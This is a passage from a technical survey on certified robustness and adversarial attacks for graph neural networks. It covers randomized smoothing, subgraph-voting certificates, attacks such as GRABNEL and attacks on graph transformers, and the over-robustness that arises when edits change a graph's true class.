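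The MUTAG experiment also has a more basic problem because the proof assumes the same regions for the clean and perturbed graphs, but a defender who receives a perturbed molecule cannot know which edges the original had. Sparsity-aware noise avoids this because it depends only on the edges of the graph received, and its proof accounts for the difference between the two graphs. Regions based on atoms, such as all carbon–carbon pairs, would also work if the attacker cannot change the atoms.

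### Convex certificates and exact verification

Smoothing treats the base classifier as a black box and certifies a vote over its predictions instead of the original network. Other methods analyse the network's layers directly. *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks* (2020), which the later transport certificate builds on, analyses a network with one graph convolution followed by pooling and a linear layer. It computes a lower bound on the margin over all graphs within the edge budgets.

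According to Osselin and colleagues, the method combines a convex relaxation with Lagrange duality. A relaxation replaces a hard set of possibilities with a larger, convex one. For example, take a unit that sets negative values to zero and whose input lies between −1 and 3. The usual relaxation allows an output of up to 0.75 at input 0, where the true output is 0. Duality replaces a budget Δ with a price λ for each changed edge, and minimises

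margin + λ · (number of changed edges − Δ).

For every permitted graph the second term is zero or negative, so the minimum can't exceed the true lowest margin. Any λ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, and the method searches for the λ that gives the tightest one. If the bound is positive, the prediction is robust with certainty, because the method uses no sampling. If it is negative, the prediction may or may not be robust. Edge budgets suit this technique because they are simple sums over node pairs. This certainty requires restricting the method to a very small network, and Osselin and colleagues add that the certificate takes a lot of computation.

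In exact verification, a solver either finds a permitted graph that changes the prediction or proves that none exists. The verifiers of Liu et al. (2025) and Lu et al. (2025) handle deeper networks than the 2020 certificate does, but running time still limits them to a few message-passing layers and small edge budgets.

### Voting over subgraphs

*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) certifies any base classifier without random sampling. It uses a hash function, which turns a string of characters into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same string. Hashing the two node numbers of an edge assigns the edge to one of 30 groups. Each group forms a subgraph with all the original nodes and features but only that group's edges. The base classifier predicts a class for each subgraph, and the most common class is the final prediction.

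Inserting or deleting an edge changes only one subgraph, so it changes at most one vote. If the predicted class leads 20 to 10, four edge changes leave it ahead by at least 16 to 14. Five could produce a tie, so they are safe only if the predicted class wins ties. The theorem as printed allows five regardless of how ties are broken, but the proof in the appendix supports five only when the predicted class wins them. With 30 subgraphs, the method can never certify more than 15 edge changes.

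On MUTAG, the vote was correct and certified against any single edge change for 92% of the test molecules. Accuracy on clean graphs was at most 3 points lower than an ordinary Graph Isomorphism Network's on six of eight datasets, and up to 15 points lower on the other two, the molecule dataset NCI1 and a Reddit dataset.

Small graphs don't have enough edges to fill 30 groups. If a molecule has 18 bonds, about 16 of its 30 subgraphs have no edges on average. These subgraphs are identical, so they all receive the same prediction, and 16 votes are a majority. The predicted class then depends only on the atoms. This does little harm on MUTAG, but it may explain the larger loss on NCI1, where edges matter more.

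Xia and colleagues report that their method achieves higher certified accuracy than three smoothing methods, including sparsity-aware smoothing, in most of their tests. However, they set p₊ = p₋ = 0.3, which removes sparsity-aware smoothing's distinguishing feature, different probabilities for adding and deleting edges. It then uses the same noise as another of the three methods, yet the two methods' base classifiers reached 67.9% and 88.9% accuracy on MUTAG. Something other than the noise must have caused this difference, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well sparsity-aware smoothing can perform.

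Hashing nodes instead of edges gives certificates against changes to nodes. If each node's features go into only one subgraph, an attacker who rewrites one node's features can change only one vote. A similar variant for inserted and deleted nodes had a certified accuracy of 59% on MUTAG against one inserted or deleted node with any number of edges. This is lower than the accuracy of always predicting the more common class, which would be about 66% under any perturbation.

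### Poisoned training graphs

The same idea works against poisoning. In *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues use a hash function to divide every training graph into 60 subgraphs. They train 60 classifiers, each on the corresponding subgraph from every training graph. They divide the test graph the same way, and each classifier votes on its own subgraph. Changing one edge in the training data affects only one classifier, and so at most one vote.

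In this edge-based version, inserting a node counts as much as all of its edges together. A node-based version counts the node as one unit, however many edges it has. To do this, it keeps only edges between nodes of the same group, about one edge in 60, and links the nodes of each group through an artificial extra node.

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for different numbers of changed training edges. Bagging, the baseline, trains each classifier on a random sample of the training graphs.

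| Dataset and method | 0 edges | 5 edges | 10 edges | 15 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS, bagging | 75.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PROTEINS, edge-based | 74.4 | 51.8 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| PROTEINS, node-based | 77.8 | 47.4 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| DD, bagging | 78.5 | 31.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DD, edge-based | 79.2 | 57.8 | 33.0 | 6.3 |
| DD, node-based | 77.1 | 34.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The gain over bagging is large, but the budgets apply to the whole training set. For PROTEINS, the training set is half the dataset, about 550 graphs, and changing ten edges in total reduces the certified accuracy to 26%. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every affected classifier switches its vote to the strongest rival class.

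Gosch, Chen and colleagues also measure perturbations by the number of changed edges. They certify predictions against attackers who poison both the graph structure and the labels in the training data.

### Voting depends on the node numbers

Both voting methods hash node numbers, so renumbering a graph sends its edges to different groups and can change the prediction. The four-node path with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 has node-number sums of 3, 5 and 7. If an edge's group is the remainder when its sum is divided by 3, each of the three groups gets one edge. Suppose the base classifier ignores the numbering and returns "harmless" for a subgraph with exactly one edge and "toxic" for any other. All three votes are then for "harmless", which certifies the prediction against any single edge change.

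If nodes 3 and 4 swap numbers, the edges become 1–2, 2–4 and 3–4, with sums 3, 6 and 7. One group now has two edges, one has a single edge and one has none. The vote is two to one for "toxic", although the graph is still the same path.

The vote is therefore not invariant, even with an invariant base classifier. Its guarantee holds for edge changes under the given numbering, but the equivalence theorem does not extend it to edit distance. The prediction in the example is not robust even at edit distance 0. An attacker who supplies the file could try different numberings until one produces the desired class, without changing any edges. In the poisoning case, renumbering one training graph can alter its contribution to all 60 classifiers, but the vote tolerates changes to at most 30. The weakness disappears only where the numbers are identifiers that the attacker cannot reassign, such as account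 numbers.

Xia and colleagues did not test renumbering, but when they reversed the order in which the two node numbers enter the hash, certified accuracy on MUTAG stayed at 92%. Other hash functions gave similar results. Renumbering would therefore probably leave average accuracy about the same, but these results do not show that individual predictions would stay the same.

Numbering the nodes by a rule based on the graph's structure would destroy the guarantee, because a single edge change could renumber many nodes and alter many subgraphs. A better repair is to average the vote over all possible assignments of node pairs to groups. The average does not depend on the numbering, and an edge change still affects only one subgraph under each assignment, so the bound stays the same. However, the average would have to be estimated from random samples, which would make the certificate probabilistic.

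### Noise that preserves a symmetry

Smoothing can also break invariance, depending on the noise. Schuchardt and colleagues show that smoothing an invariant base classifier preserves invariance if two conditions hold. First, renumbering the nodes and then adding noise must give the same distribution of graphs as adding noise and then renumbering. Second, the rule that combines the predictions on noisy graphs into a final answer must respect the same symmetry, as a majority vote over classes always does.

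Equal flip probabilities meet the condition because renumbering the nodes leaves them unchanged. Sparsity-aware noise also meets it because its probabilities depend only on whether two nodes share an edge, which renumbering does not change. Certificates from both kinds of noise therefore extend to edit distance. Regions tied to fixed positions in the adjacency matrix fail the condition. In the synthetic graphs of Osselin and colleagues, shuffling the node numbers would put the heavy noise on part of the structure that determines the class. Regions based on atoms would meet the condition because they move with the nodes.

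Even when the noise doesn't depend on how nodes are numbered, a smoothed classifier may distinguish graphs that its base classifier cannot. When all nodes have the same features, a message-passing network gives the same output for a six-node cycle and for two separate triangles. If the noise deletes one edge, it leaves a six-node path in the first case and a three-node path and a triangle in the second, and a network can tell these apart. The smoothed classifier may therefore assign the cycle and the two triangles to different classes. Ruling this out requires a certificate for four edge flips, whereas the base classifier needs no certificate because its output is the same for both graphs.

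### Choosing the cost of each edit

An invariant classifier also allows certificates for edit distances with unequal costs. Schuchardt and colleagues measure structural changes as

c₊ · (number of inserted edges) + c₋ · (number of deleted edges),

with two similar terms for features, and take the minimum over all renumberings. Earlier deterministic certificates could only give an operation a cost of 1 or forbid it.

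For sparsity-aware smoothing, the two radii are enough to certify predictions when insertions and deletions have different weights. If an insertion counts as 2 and a deletion as 1, a budget of 4 allows four deletions, one insertion with two deletions, or two insertions. The prediction is certified if the radii cover each of these combinations. For deterministic methods, including the 2020 convex certificate, finding the most damaging edits within the budget becomes a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. This problem is hard in general, but it can be solved efficiently when there are only two different edit weights.

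Schuchardt and colleagues measured certified accuracy for node classification on Cora-ML, using a two-layer graph convolutional network and flip probabilities p₊ = 0.001 and p₋ = 0.8. Raising the cost of insertions clearly increased certified accuracy at a given budget, while raising the cost of deletions had almost no effect. They infer that insertions are much more effective than deletions at changing predictions.

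Part of this difference comes from the noise. With these flip probabilities, certifying ten deletions requires a vote above 94.6%, while certifying ten insertions requires one above 99.997%, whatever the base classifier is. Insertions would therefore be harder to certify even for a network equally sensitive to both. A second experiment used a convex certificate without noise, so this objection does not apply to it. It covered changes to features instead of edges, and the cost assigned to insertions again mattered more.

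### Coverage of each method

In the table, "edit distance" assumes an invariant base classifier, so that the equivalence theorem applies.

| Method | Distance certified | Operations covered | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bounds | The distance in the bound, such as Tree Mover's Distance | All changes that the distance measures | Known Lipschitz constant; often loose |
| Equal noise, Gao and colleagues | Edit distance | Edge insertions and deletions | Any base classifier; small chance of error |
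| Sparsity-aware noise, Bojchevski and colleagues | Edit distance with separate radii | Insertions and deletions of edges and binary features | Any base classifier; small chance of error |
| Structure-aware noise, Osselin and colleagues | One edge count per region; edit distance only if regions move with the nodes | Edge flips inside the chosen regions | Any base classifier; regions fixed beforehand; small chance of error |
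| Convex certificate (2020) | Edit distance, with edge budgets | Edge insertions and deletions | One graph convolution, pooling and a linear layer |
| Transport certificate, Jin and colleagues | Edge budgets plus a transport limit | Edge changes that keep the graph connected | One linear graph convolution |
| Exact verification (2025) | Edit distance, with global and local budgets | Edge insertions and deletions | Message-passing networks with few layers; small budgets |
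| Subgraph voting, Xia and colleagues | Edge or node count under one numbering | Changes to edges, features or nodes, depending on the division | Any base classifier; vote not invariant |
| Subgraph voting for poisoning, Li and colleagues | Edge and node count under one numbering, over all training graphs | Changes to edges, features and nodes | Any architecture; 60 trained classifiers; vote not invariant |
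| Chosen edit costs, Schuchardt and colleagues | Edit distance with unequal costs | Insertions and deletions of edges and binary features | Same as for the underlying certificate |

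## What attacks on graph classifiers find under different limits

A certificate bounds a classifier's robustness from below, and a successful attack bounds it from above. If a certificate covers two edge changes and an attack succeeds with five, the largest number of changes the prediction can withstand is two, three or four. Attacks don't need a separate proof for each architecture, so they are often the only evidence available for large models. An attack's result depends on the limits placed on it and on how well it searches.

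### Searching a discrete perturbation set

A greedy attack tries every permitted flip, keeps the one that raises the classifier's loss most, and repeats. With three flips in a 17-node graph, it runs the classifier at most 408 times, although the perturbation set contains 419,357 graphs. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues point out in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that one greedy run also provides an attack for every smaller number of flips, but that greedy attacks tend to be relatively weak.

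An attacker who knows the network's weights can use gradients. Like the LR-BCD attack described earlier, a gradient attack represents each flip by a number b between 0 and 1. The simplest version flips the pairs for which the loss rises most steeply with b. Projected gradient descent instead takes many small steps and keeps the sum of the numbers within the budget. It then treats the numbers as probabilities, samples several sets of flips and keeps the most damaging set.

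Slopes can mislead, because the attacker can only use b = 0 (no flip) or b = 1 (a complete flip). Suppose the loss changes by 2b − 3b². The slope at b = 0 is 2, so the flip appears to help the attacker, but the complete flip lowers the loss by 1.

An attacker without access to the weights has to learn from the classifier's outputs. RL-S2V, an attack from 2018, uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that picks edges one at a time. The trained policy can attack a new graph without further search, but training it takes many queries on a separate set of graphs. Query-only search methods, such as random search and genetic algorithms, need no training. Random search submits randomly perturbed graphs, while a genetic algorithm keeps the most damaging graphs found so far and varies them.

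### An attack that predicts the loss

Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, try to succeed with as few queries as possible. Bayesian optimisation fits a cheap statistical model to the results so far, then uses the model's predictions and its uncertainty to choose the next trial. Their attack, GRABNEL, reads only the class probabilities and maximises

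log p(most likely wrong class) − log p(true class).

This loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. If a two-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.7, the loss is log(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85.

GRABNEL predicts the loss of an untested graph from how many of its nodes get each colour in the 1-WL test, by default after one round. One colour might stand for a carbon atom with two carbon neighbours and one oxygen neighbour. A linear regression maps these counts to the loss. There can be more colours than queries, so the regression uses a prior that pushes the coefficients of uninformative colours towards zero. The regression only has to work for slightly altered versions of one graph, which is easier than the classifier's own task.

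The attack next queries a graph with a high expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the graph's loss would exceed the highest loss so far, according to the regression. A genetic algorithm looks for such graphs. It varies a promising flip u–v by keeping one of the two nodes and replacing the other. This search uses only the regression, so it requires no queries.

GRABNEL divides its queries into stages, one for each permitted flip. In each stage, it tries graphs that differ from the current base graph by a single flip. If none of them fools the classifier, the most damaging one becomes the base for the next stage. The attack therefore tries a second flip only after the single flips it tried have failed, and a later stage can undo an earlier flip.

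### A budget that grows with the square of the graph

Wan and colleagues allow the attacker 0.03n² flips in a graph with n nodes and 40 queries per flip, up to 20,000 queries. The flip limit grows much faster than the number of edges in a sparse graph. In PROTEINS, a two-class dataset of protein structures, the average graph has 39 nodes and 73 edges, so the attacker gets about 46 flips and 1,800 queries. At the same ratio of edges to nodes, the attacker gets more flips than there are edges in any graph with more than 62 nodes. On a Reddit dataset with 509 nodes and 595 edges per graph, 0.03n² would be about 7,800 flips, so they limited the attacker to 3% of the edges instead, or about 18 flips.

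The table gives accuracy in per cent for a graph convolutional network (GCN) and a Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN). IMDB-M and COLLAB are datasets of collaboration networks. The gradient attack has access to the model's weights, while the other attacks have access only to its class probabilities.

| Dataset and network | Clean | Random search | Genetic | Gradient | GRABNEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
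| PROTEINS, GCN | 71.7 | 19.5 | 14.9 | 50.6 | 10.8 |
| PROTEINS, GIN | 70.5 | 23.2 | 15.5 | 11.9 | 10.7 |
| COLLAB, GCN | 79.7 | 67.0 | 58.6 | 36.7 | 35.4 |
| COLLAB, GIN | 80.8 | 73.0 | 72.3 | 54.0 | 57.3 |
| IMDB-M, GCN | 50.5 | 47.4 | 47.8 | 39.3 | 45.2 |
| IMDB-M, GIN | 48.9 | 40.4 | 39.7 | 37.6 | 38.2 |
| Reddit, GCN | 45.2 | 32.8 | 28.3 | – | 23.7 |
| Reddit, GIN | 48.4 | 42.8 | 42.4 | – | 29.3 |

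The attacks target only graphs that the classifier labels correctly. Against the GCN, GRABNEL succeeded on about 85% of these graphs in PROTEINS, 56% in COLLAB and 10% in IMDB-M. Random search succeeded on 73% in PROTEINS, so much of GRABNEL's success there comes from the large budget. The gradient attack did far worse than random search on the same network, even though it had access to the weights.

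Predicting the loss helps GRABNEL mainly when the attacker can make few changes. At the original budget, a version that worked in the same stages but chose flips at random did as well as GRABNEL. With 0.003n² flips, about five in an average PROTEINS graph, GRABNEL reduced the GCN's accuracy to 26.4%, while the random version reduced it to 32.1%. With 0.001n², or between one and two flips, GRABNEL still succeeded on roughly a quarter of the graphs it targeted, leaving accuracy at 52.6%, compared with 60.5% for the random version.

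Wan and colleagues also compared GRABNEL with RL-S2V on random graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, labeled by their number of connected components. The attacker could change one edge, provided the number of components stayed the same. GRABNEL did more damage than RL-S2V and needed orders of magnitude fewer queries in total. Many of its insertions created rings, which were rare in the original graphs.

### Free flips, rewiring and swaps

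Wan and colleagues attacked the GCN on PROTEINS under three sets of rules to see how much restrictions reduce the attack's success. The first allowed any edge flip. The second allowed insertions only between nodes at most two steps apart, and the attack succeeded about as often. The third and strictest allowed only rewiring, which moved an edge u–v to u–w, with w at most two steps from u, and the success rate fell slightly.

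An attacker can therefore do nearly as much damage without changing the number of edges. However, the test used a large budget, 0.03n², which can hide how much a restriction weakens the attack. Each rewiring move also makes two edits. If the budget counts a move as one change, the rewiring attacker can reach graphs at twice the edit distance available to an attacker who flips edges freely, so the two success rates are not measured at equal distances.

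Flipping edges makes little sense when edges have weights. In another experiment, each graph represented a handwritten digit, with about 75 image regions as nodes and the distances between them as edge weights. The attacker could swap the weights of two edges that shared a node. The network had about 95% accuracy before the attack, and GRABNEL fooled it on nearly every image with an average of 1.84 swaps. This shows that the network relies on very few edges. However, the number of swaps is a crude measure of the size of a perturbation, because swapping two nearly equal weights counts as much as swapping two very different ones.

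### Where the adversarial edges fall

The flips that GRABNEL found tended to lie close together, and many shared an end node. This explains why the two-step limit on insertions weakened the attack so little. It also agrees with Kenlay and colleagues' bound, in which edits concentrated at one node can change a filter's output more than scattered ones. Part of the pattern may come from the search, since the genetic algorithm keeps one end of a promising flip. A local budget of one change per node would rule out every attack in which two flips share a node, so local budgets may restrict these attacks more than the reduction in the size of the perturbation set suggests.

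Many flips also altered communities, groups of nodes with many edges inside the group and few to the outside. On IMDB-M, attacks on the GCN merged communities or deleted edges within them. Attacks on the GIN instead added edges within communities and deleted edges between them. Both networks seem to rely on community structure, but neither weakening nor strengthening communities fools both. Wan and colleagues drew these conclusions by inspecting examples, which does not show how common each pattern is.

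### Relaxing a graph transformer

*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2025) attacks graph transformers, networks in which every node can receive information from every other node in a single layer, with attention weights that determine how much each node contributes. Plain attention ignores the edges, so most graph transformers add positional encodings, which describe each node's place in the graph. Many encodings are defined only when every edge is either present or absent, which blocks gradient attacks. Foth and colleagues therefore build a relaxed version of each model that accepts fractional edges and agrees with the original when all edges are 0 or 1.

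- **Degrees and shortest paths.** Graphormer looks up a learned vector for each whole-number degree. For a node with degree 2.3, the relaxed model adds 0.7 times the vector for degree 2 and 0.3 times the vector for degree 3. In shortest paths, an edge of weight a has length 1/a. An edge of weight 0.5 therefore has length 2, and one of weight 0.01 has length 100, so it rarely creates a shortcut.
- **Random walks.** GRIT uses the probabilities of moving from one node to another in a given number of steps. These already vary smoothly with the edge weights.
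- **Spectral encodings.** SAN and GPS use eigenvectors of the Laplacian. Their gradients become unstable when two eigenvalues are close and have no definite value when they coincide. The relaxed models use a first-order formula for how a small change to the matrix moves its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
- **Attention along edges.** SAN and Polynormer also have attention weights that depend on which nodes are neighbours. The relaxed models add the logarithm of the edge weight to the attention score, so an edge of weight 0 has no influence.

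The attack then runs projected gradient descent on random blocks of node pairs for 125 steps, samples 20 sets of flips and keeps the strongest.

### Edge changes and node injection give different rankings

The study used two perturbation models. The attacker could flip edges in Reddit Threads, where the task is to decide whether a graph of replies comes from a discussion, and in CLUSTER, a node-classification dataset. The attacker could only inject nodes in two fake-news datasets, politifact and gossipcop, where each graph is a tree of retweets with the news item at its root. Each injected node was an account from another graph in the dataset, with its real features, and represented an existing user who also retweets the item. The graph had to remain a tree. Foth and colleagues left out molecules, the most common application of graph transformers, because they consider attacks on them of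 little practical relevance.

Node injection needs one more relaxation, because a new node may be only partly present. Its presence is the probability that at least one of its edges connects it to the graph. With edges of weight 0.5 and 0.2 to existing nodes, this probability is 1 − 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.6. The lower the probability, the less weight the relaxed model gives the node in the attention and readout.

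On Reddit Threads, all the models lost accuracy at similar rates as the edge budget grew. The accuracy of most models fell close to zero when the attacker could change up to 80% of the edges, which is unsurprising because the nodes have no features. Under node injection, the models differed much more. Changing 2% of the edges halved the accuracy of some models. In an average gossipcop graph, which has 58 nodes, this is about one extra retweet. With a 10% budget, Graphormer's accuracy on gossipcop fell from 98% to 38%, while SAN's fell only from 98% to 89.5%. The GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers, but on CLUSTER all the transformers were more accurate than the message-passing networks at small edge budgets.

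These results don't separate the effect of the threat model from that of the dataset, since each dataset had only one kind of attack. The CLUSTER dataset allows a cleaner comparison, although its task is node classification. Each graph has six groups of nodes, and one node in each group is marked with its group. Foth and colleagues attacked the same models with and without permission to change the edges of these six nodes. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the strongest tested variant of the tailored attack, with a budget of 1% of the edges.

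| Model | Clean | Any edge | No edges at the six revealing nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 76.1 | 53.9 | 62.9 |
| Graphormer | 77.9 | 46.8 | 60.0 |
| GRIT | 79.0 | 44.1 | 65.3 |

GRIT was the least robust of the three models when the attacker could change any edge, and the most robust when the revealing nodes were off limits. The dataset, the models and the number of changes were the same in both cases, so the ranking depended on which edges the attacker could change.

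The graph-level results are somewhat uncertain because the study attacked only 50 test graphs per dataset, so each graph accounts for two percentage points. Robustness also depends on training. Graphormer was one of the least robust models before adversarial training against node injection, but afterward it was far more robust than a GCN trained the same way.

A model that uses spectral encodings can also give different outputs for two copies of the same graph if it doesn't correct for the arbitrary signs of eigenvectors. An eigenvector remains an eigenvector when all its signs are reversed, so the sign that the software returns may change when the nodes are renumbered. Renumbering has a distance of zero under the definition of Schuchardt and colleagues, but an ordinary edge attack may miss these failures because it keeps the numbering fixed.

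### Why a failed attack proves little

A failed attack shows only that the graphs it tried do not fool the classifier. On PROTEINS, random search lowered the accuracy of Graph U-Net, a network that repeatedly shrinks and restores the graph, from 79.5% to 75.0%. GRABNEL lowered it to 58.8% with the same budget, so random search alone would have made the network seem too robust. SAN's strong results under node injection may also overstate its robustness. On Reddit Threads, the attack tailored to SAN did less damage than perturbations copied from an attack on a GCN, so SAN's gradients may be unreliable for finding damaging perturbations.

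In node classification, this problem once made a group of defences look better than they were. In 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences and re-tested seven of the most popular ones with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Earlier evaluations had mostly created perturbations for an undefended network and then applied them to the defended one.

One of the seven, SVD-GCN, replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation that filters out most adversarial edges. Ordinary attacks waste their budget on edges that the filter removes, and gradients through the approximation are unstable. The adaptive attack estimates how much of each edge flip will survive the filter and favours flips that survive, such as links to nodes with many neighbours. On the citation network Cora-ML, it reduced accuracy to 9% by changing 5% of the edges after training. A first version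 of this attack took three days to design, compared with half an hour for the attack on Jaccard-GCN, a defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes.

Across the seven defences, adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average, and almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN. Robustness here is the area between a model's accuracy curve over increasing budgets and the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges, rescaled so that 0 means no better than ignoring the edges and 1 means perfect accuracy. GNNGuard, which gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, scored 0.39 on Cora-ML against perturbations made for the undefended GCN, while the GCN itself scored 0.21. GNNGuard scored only 0.15 against an attack tailored to it, so its apparent advantage came from testing it with perturbations made for a different model.

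### The 2026 benchmark

In their May 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues compare seven attacks under the same conditions, again in node classification. GNNGuard was the best defence on three citation networks, with only about 5% of the targeted nodes misclassified after one change made at test time. Ngo and colleagues study attackers who do not know which defence they face, and they exclude fully adaptive attacks. Their low error rates therefore apply to a less informed attacker and do not contradict the 2022 result.

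A simple attack chose edges using only node degrees and features, with no gradients or trained model. Against defended networks on the citation datasets, it was the most damaging in 19 of 45 test-time settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. More elaborate attacks may lose their advantage against defended networks because they optimise against a different network.

Attack success also depends on which nodes are targeted. Earlier studies usually selected nodes by the classifier's confidence, which can leave out nodes with many neighbours. The attacks fooled undefended networks on only 5% to 28% of these high-degree nodes. Tuning the victim network also affected results, changing the misclassification rate for one attack on a GIN by about 15 percentage points on average.

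The ranking of attacks also did not carry over to other kinds of graph. Nettack had an average rank of 1.6 among the seven attacks on the citation networks, where neighbours usually share a class, but 5.5 on two web networks where neighbours often belong to different classes. On one of the web networks, GNNGuard had an error rate of zero under every attack because it deleted all the edges. Only three of the seven attacks finished within 120 hours on a network of 169,343 nodes.

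These numbers do not transfer to graph classification, where the attacker targets whole graphs instead of nodes, but the same sources of error apply. A success rate still depends on which graphs the study attacks, how carefully it tunes the victim model, and whether the attack takes that model's design into account.

### Foundation models and attacks that change no edges

A graph foundation model is a single pretrained model that works on graphs from many domains, such as citation networks and online shops. It first converts every input into a shared representation. Some models also read text, including a written description of each class. In *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (July 2026), Kumar and Mishra attacked six such models on node classification and link prediction. The attacks changed only inputs that the model accepts, and the table gives the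 share of clean performance they removed.

| Model | What the attacker changes | Highest loss on any dataset | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny | Node features | 98% | 76% |
| ZeroG | Class descriptions | 69% | 32% |
| OFA | Class descriptions | 63% | 59% |
| AnyGraph | Edges | 47% | 31% |
| OpenGraph | Edges | 30% | 17% |

Three models lost more than half their performance on at least one dataset, and none of these three attacks changed an edge. Changing about four feature entries per node halved GraphAny's accuracy. Rewording one class description in ZeroG and OFA shifted every node's score for that class. This worked on citation networks but had no effect on two social networks with only two classes. The sixth model, GFT, has no entry because Kumar and Mishra could attack it only by altering its internal representation, which a real attacker cannot submit as input.

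An edge budget cannot limit an attack on class descriptions, because the attack leaves the graph unchanged and the edit distance is 0. Even a certificate against every possible edge change would not cover it. A feature budget cannot limit the attack either, because a class description belongs to no node. The threat model needs a separate limit on the text. Kumar and Mishra required the new wording to stay semantically similar to the old wording, but text similarity scores usually come from another trained model, so the perturbation set also depends on that model.

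The low figure for OpenGraph is partly due to the attack. OpenGraph computes its representation from a matrix decomposition, and ordinary gradient ascent had almost no effect on it. An attack based on how edge changes rotate the decomposition's vectors removed 15% of the accuracy by changing a tenth of the edges, five times as much as random flips removed. On three citation networks, Kumar and Mishra also took the edge changes produced by older attacks designed for a plain GCN and applied them to OpenGraph, which did even more damage. The new attack's results therefore understate how vulnerable the model is to edge changes.

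## Whether a small perturbation keeps the true class

Replacing the six-node cycle with the two triangles fools a classifier only if both graphs belong to the same class. If they do not, a classifier that changes its prediction is right to do so. The robustness condition demands the same prediction either way, so it relies on an assumption. If c(G) is the true class of G, then

c(G′) = c(G) for every G′ in B(G, ε).

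Most studies leave this assumption unstated and untested, because nobody knows the true class of an edited graph. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, tested it for node classification by putting a reference classifier g in place of the unknown c. They look at inputs on which the tested classifier f agrees with g before the attack, and separate two kinds of failure:

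- In an adversarial example, g keeps its answer after the perturbation and f changes its own.
- In an over-robust example, g changes its answer and f keeps its own.

A conventional robustness test counts an over-robust example as a success. A classifier that labels every graph harmless is robust at every perturbation radius, but it is over-robust wherever an edit makes a harmless molecule toxic.

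### A random-graph model with a known best classifier

Gosch and colleagues generated their graphs with a contextual stochastic block model. The model assigns each node to one of two classes with equal probability and draws its features at random around a point that depends on the class. Two nodes share an edge with probability p = 0.63% if they belong to the same class and q = 0.15% if they don't. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, a node has about three neighbours in its own class and fewer than one in the other, much as in the citation network Cora.

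The parameter K is the distance between the two class centres, measured in standard deviations of the features. A larger K makes the classes easier to distinguish by their features. At K = 1, the best possible classifier reaches 68.4% accuracy from the features alone and 91.7% with the edges as well. At K = 5, it reaches 99.3% from the features alone.

The task is to classify a new node v in a graph where the classes of all other nodes are known. The best possible classifier, known as the Bayes classifier, picks the more probable class given everything visible, and it serves as the reference g. Apart from a small correction for nodes that v is not joined to, the log-odds that v belongs to class 1 rather than class 0 are

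2μ·x / σ² + log(p/q) · (neighbours in class 1 − neighbours in class 0),

where x holds the features of v, σ is their standard deviation, and μ and −μ are the centres of the two classes. Since log(p/q) is about 1.44, each edge shifts the log-odds by 1.44. The features of a typical class-1 node contribute K²/2, which is 0.5 at K = 1. If this node has three neighbours in class 1 and one in class 0, its log-odds are about 3.4. Two new edges to class 0 lower them to 0.5, and a third makes them negative, so class 0 becomes more probable. At K = 5 the features contribute 12.5, and the same node would need eleven new edges.

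Gosch and colleagues connected each test node to Δ nodes of the other class and checked whether this changed the Bayes classifier's prediction. The table gives the percentage of nodes whose prediction changed.

| Edge changes allowed at the node | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
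| 4 | 76.5 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| The node's degree | 75.7 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| The node's degree + 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

When the prediction depends on the edges, even small local budgets can change the true class of many nodes. The percentages count nodes whose perturbation set contains at least one class-changing graph, not how common such graphs are within the set. If three new edges go to randomly chosen nodes, all three reach the other class only about one time in eight. But under a worst-case definition, one class-changing graph is enough to break the assumption. A classifier that withstands every set of three changes at K = 1 gives the wrong answer on 46.8% of these edited graphs.

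### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues measure over-robustness by comparing how many changes leave a prediction the same with how many do so before the Bayes class changes. If a prediction stays the same through ten changes but the Bayes class stays the same only through the first seven, 30% of the prediction's robustness is over-robustness. A graph convolutional network's over-robustness was 30.3% with a budget equal to the node's degree and K = 0.5. Combining the network's prediction with the result of spreading other nodes' known classes along the edges reduced this to 20.9% without loss of accuracy.

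The result depends on the attack. The 30.3% comes from a deliberately weak attack that links the target to nodes with similar features but the other class. Such links change the Bayes class as fast as any others but have little effect on the network. Under Nettack, which looks for links that fool the network, the figure fell to 11.4%. With strong attacks, correcting for over-robustness also left the ranking of the models unchanged, so the correction may affect published comparisons of models less than it affects the absolute radii.

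For nodes with a single neighbour in the citation network Cora-ML, the median number of inserted edges that left the prediction unchanged was more than ten, all to nodes of one other class. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness but cannot confirm it, because no reference classifier is available for real graphs.

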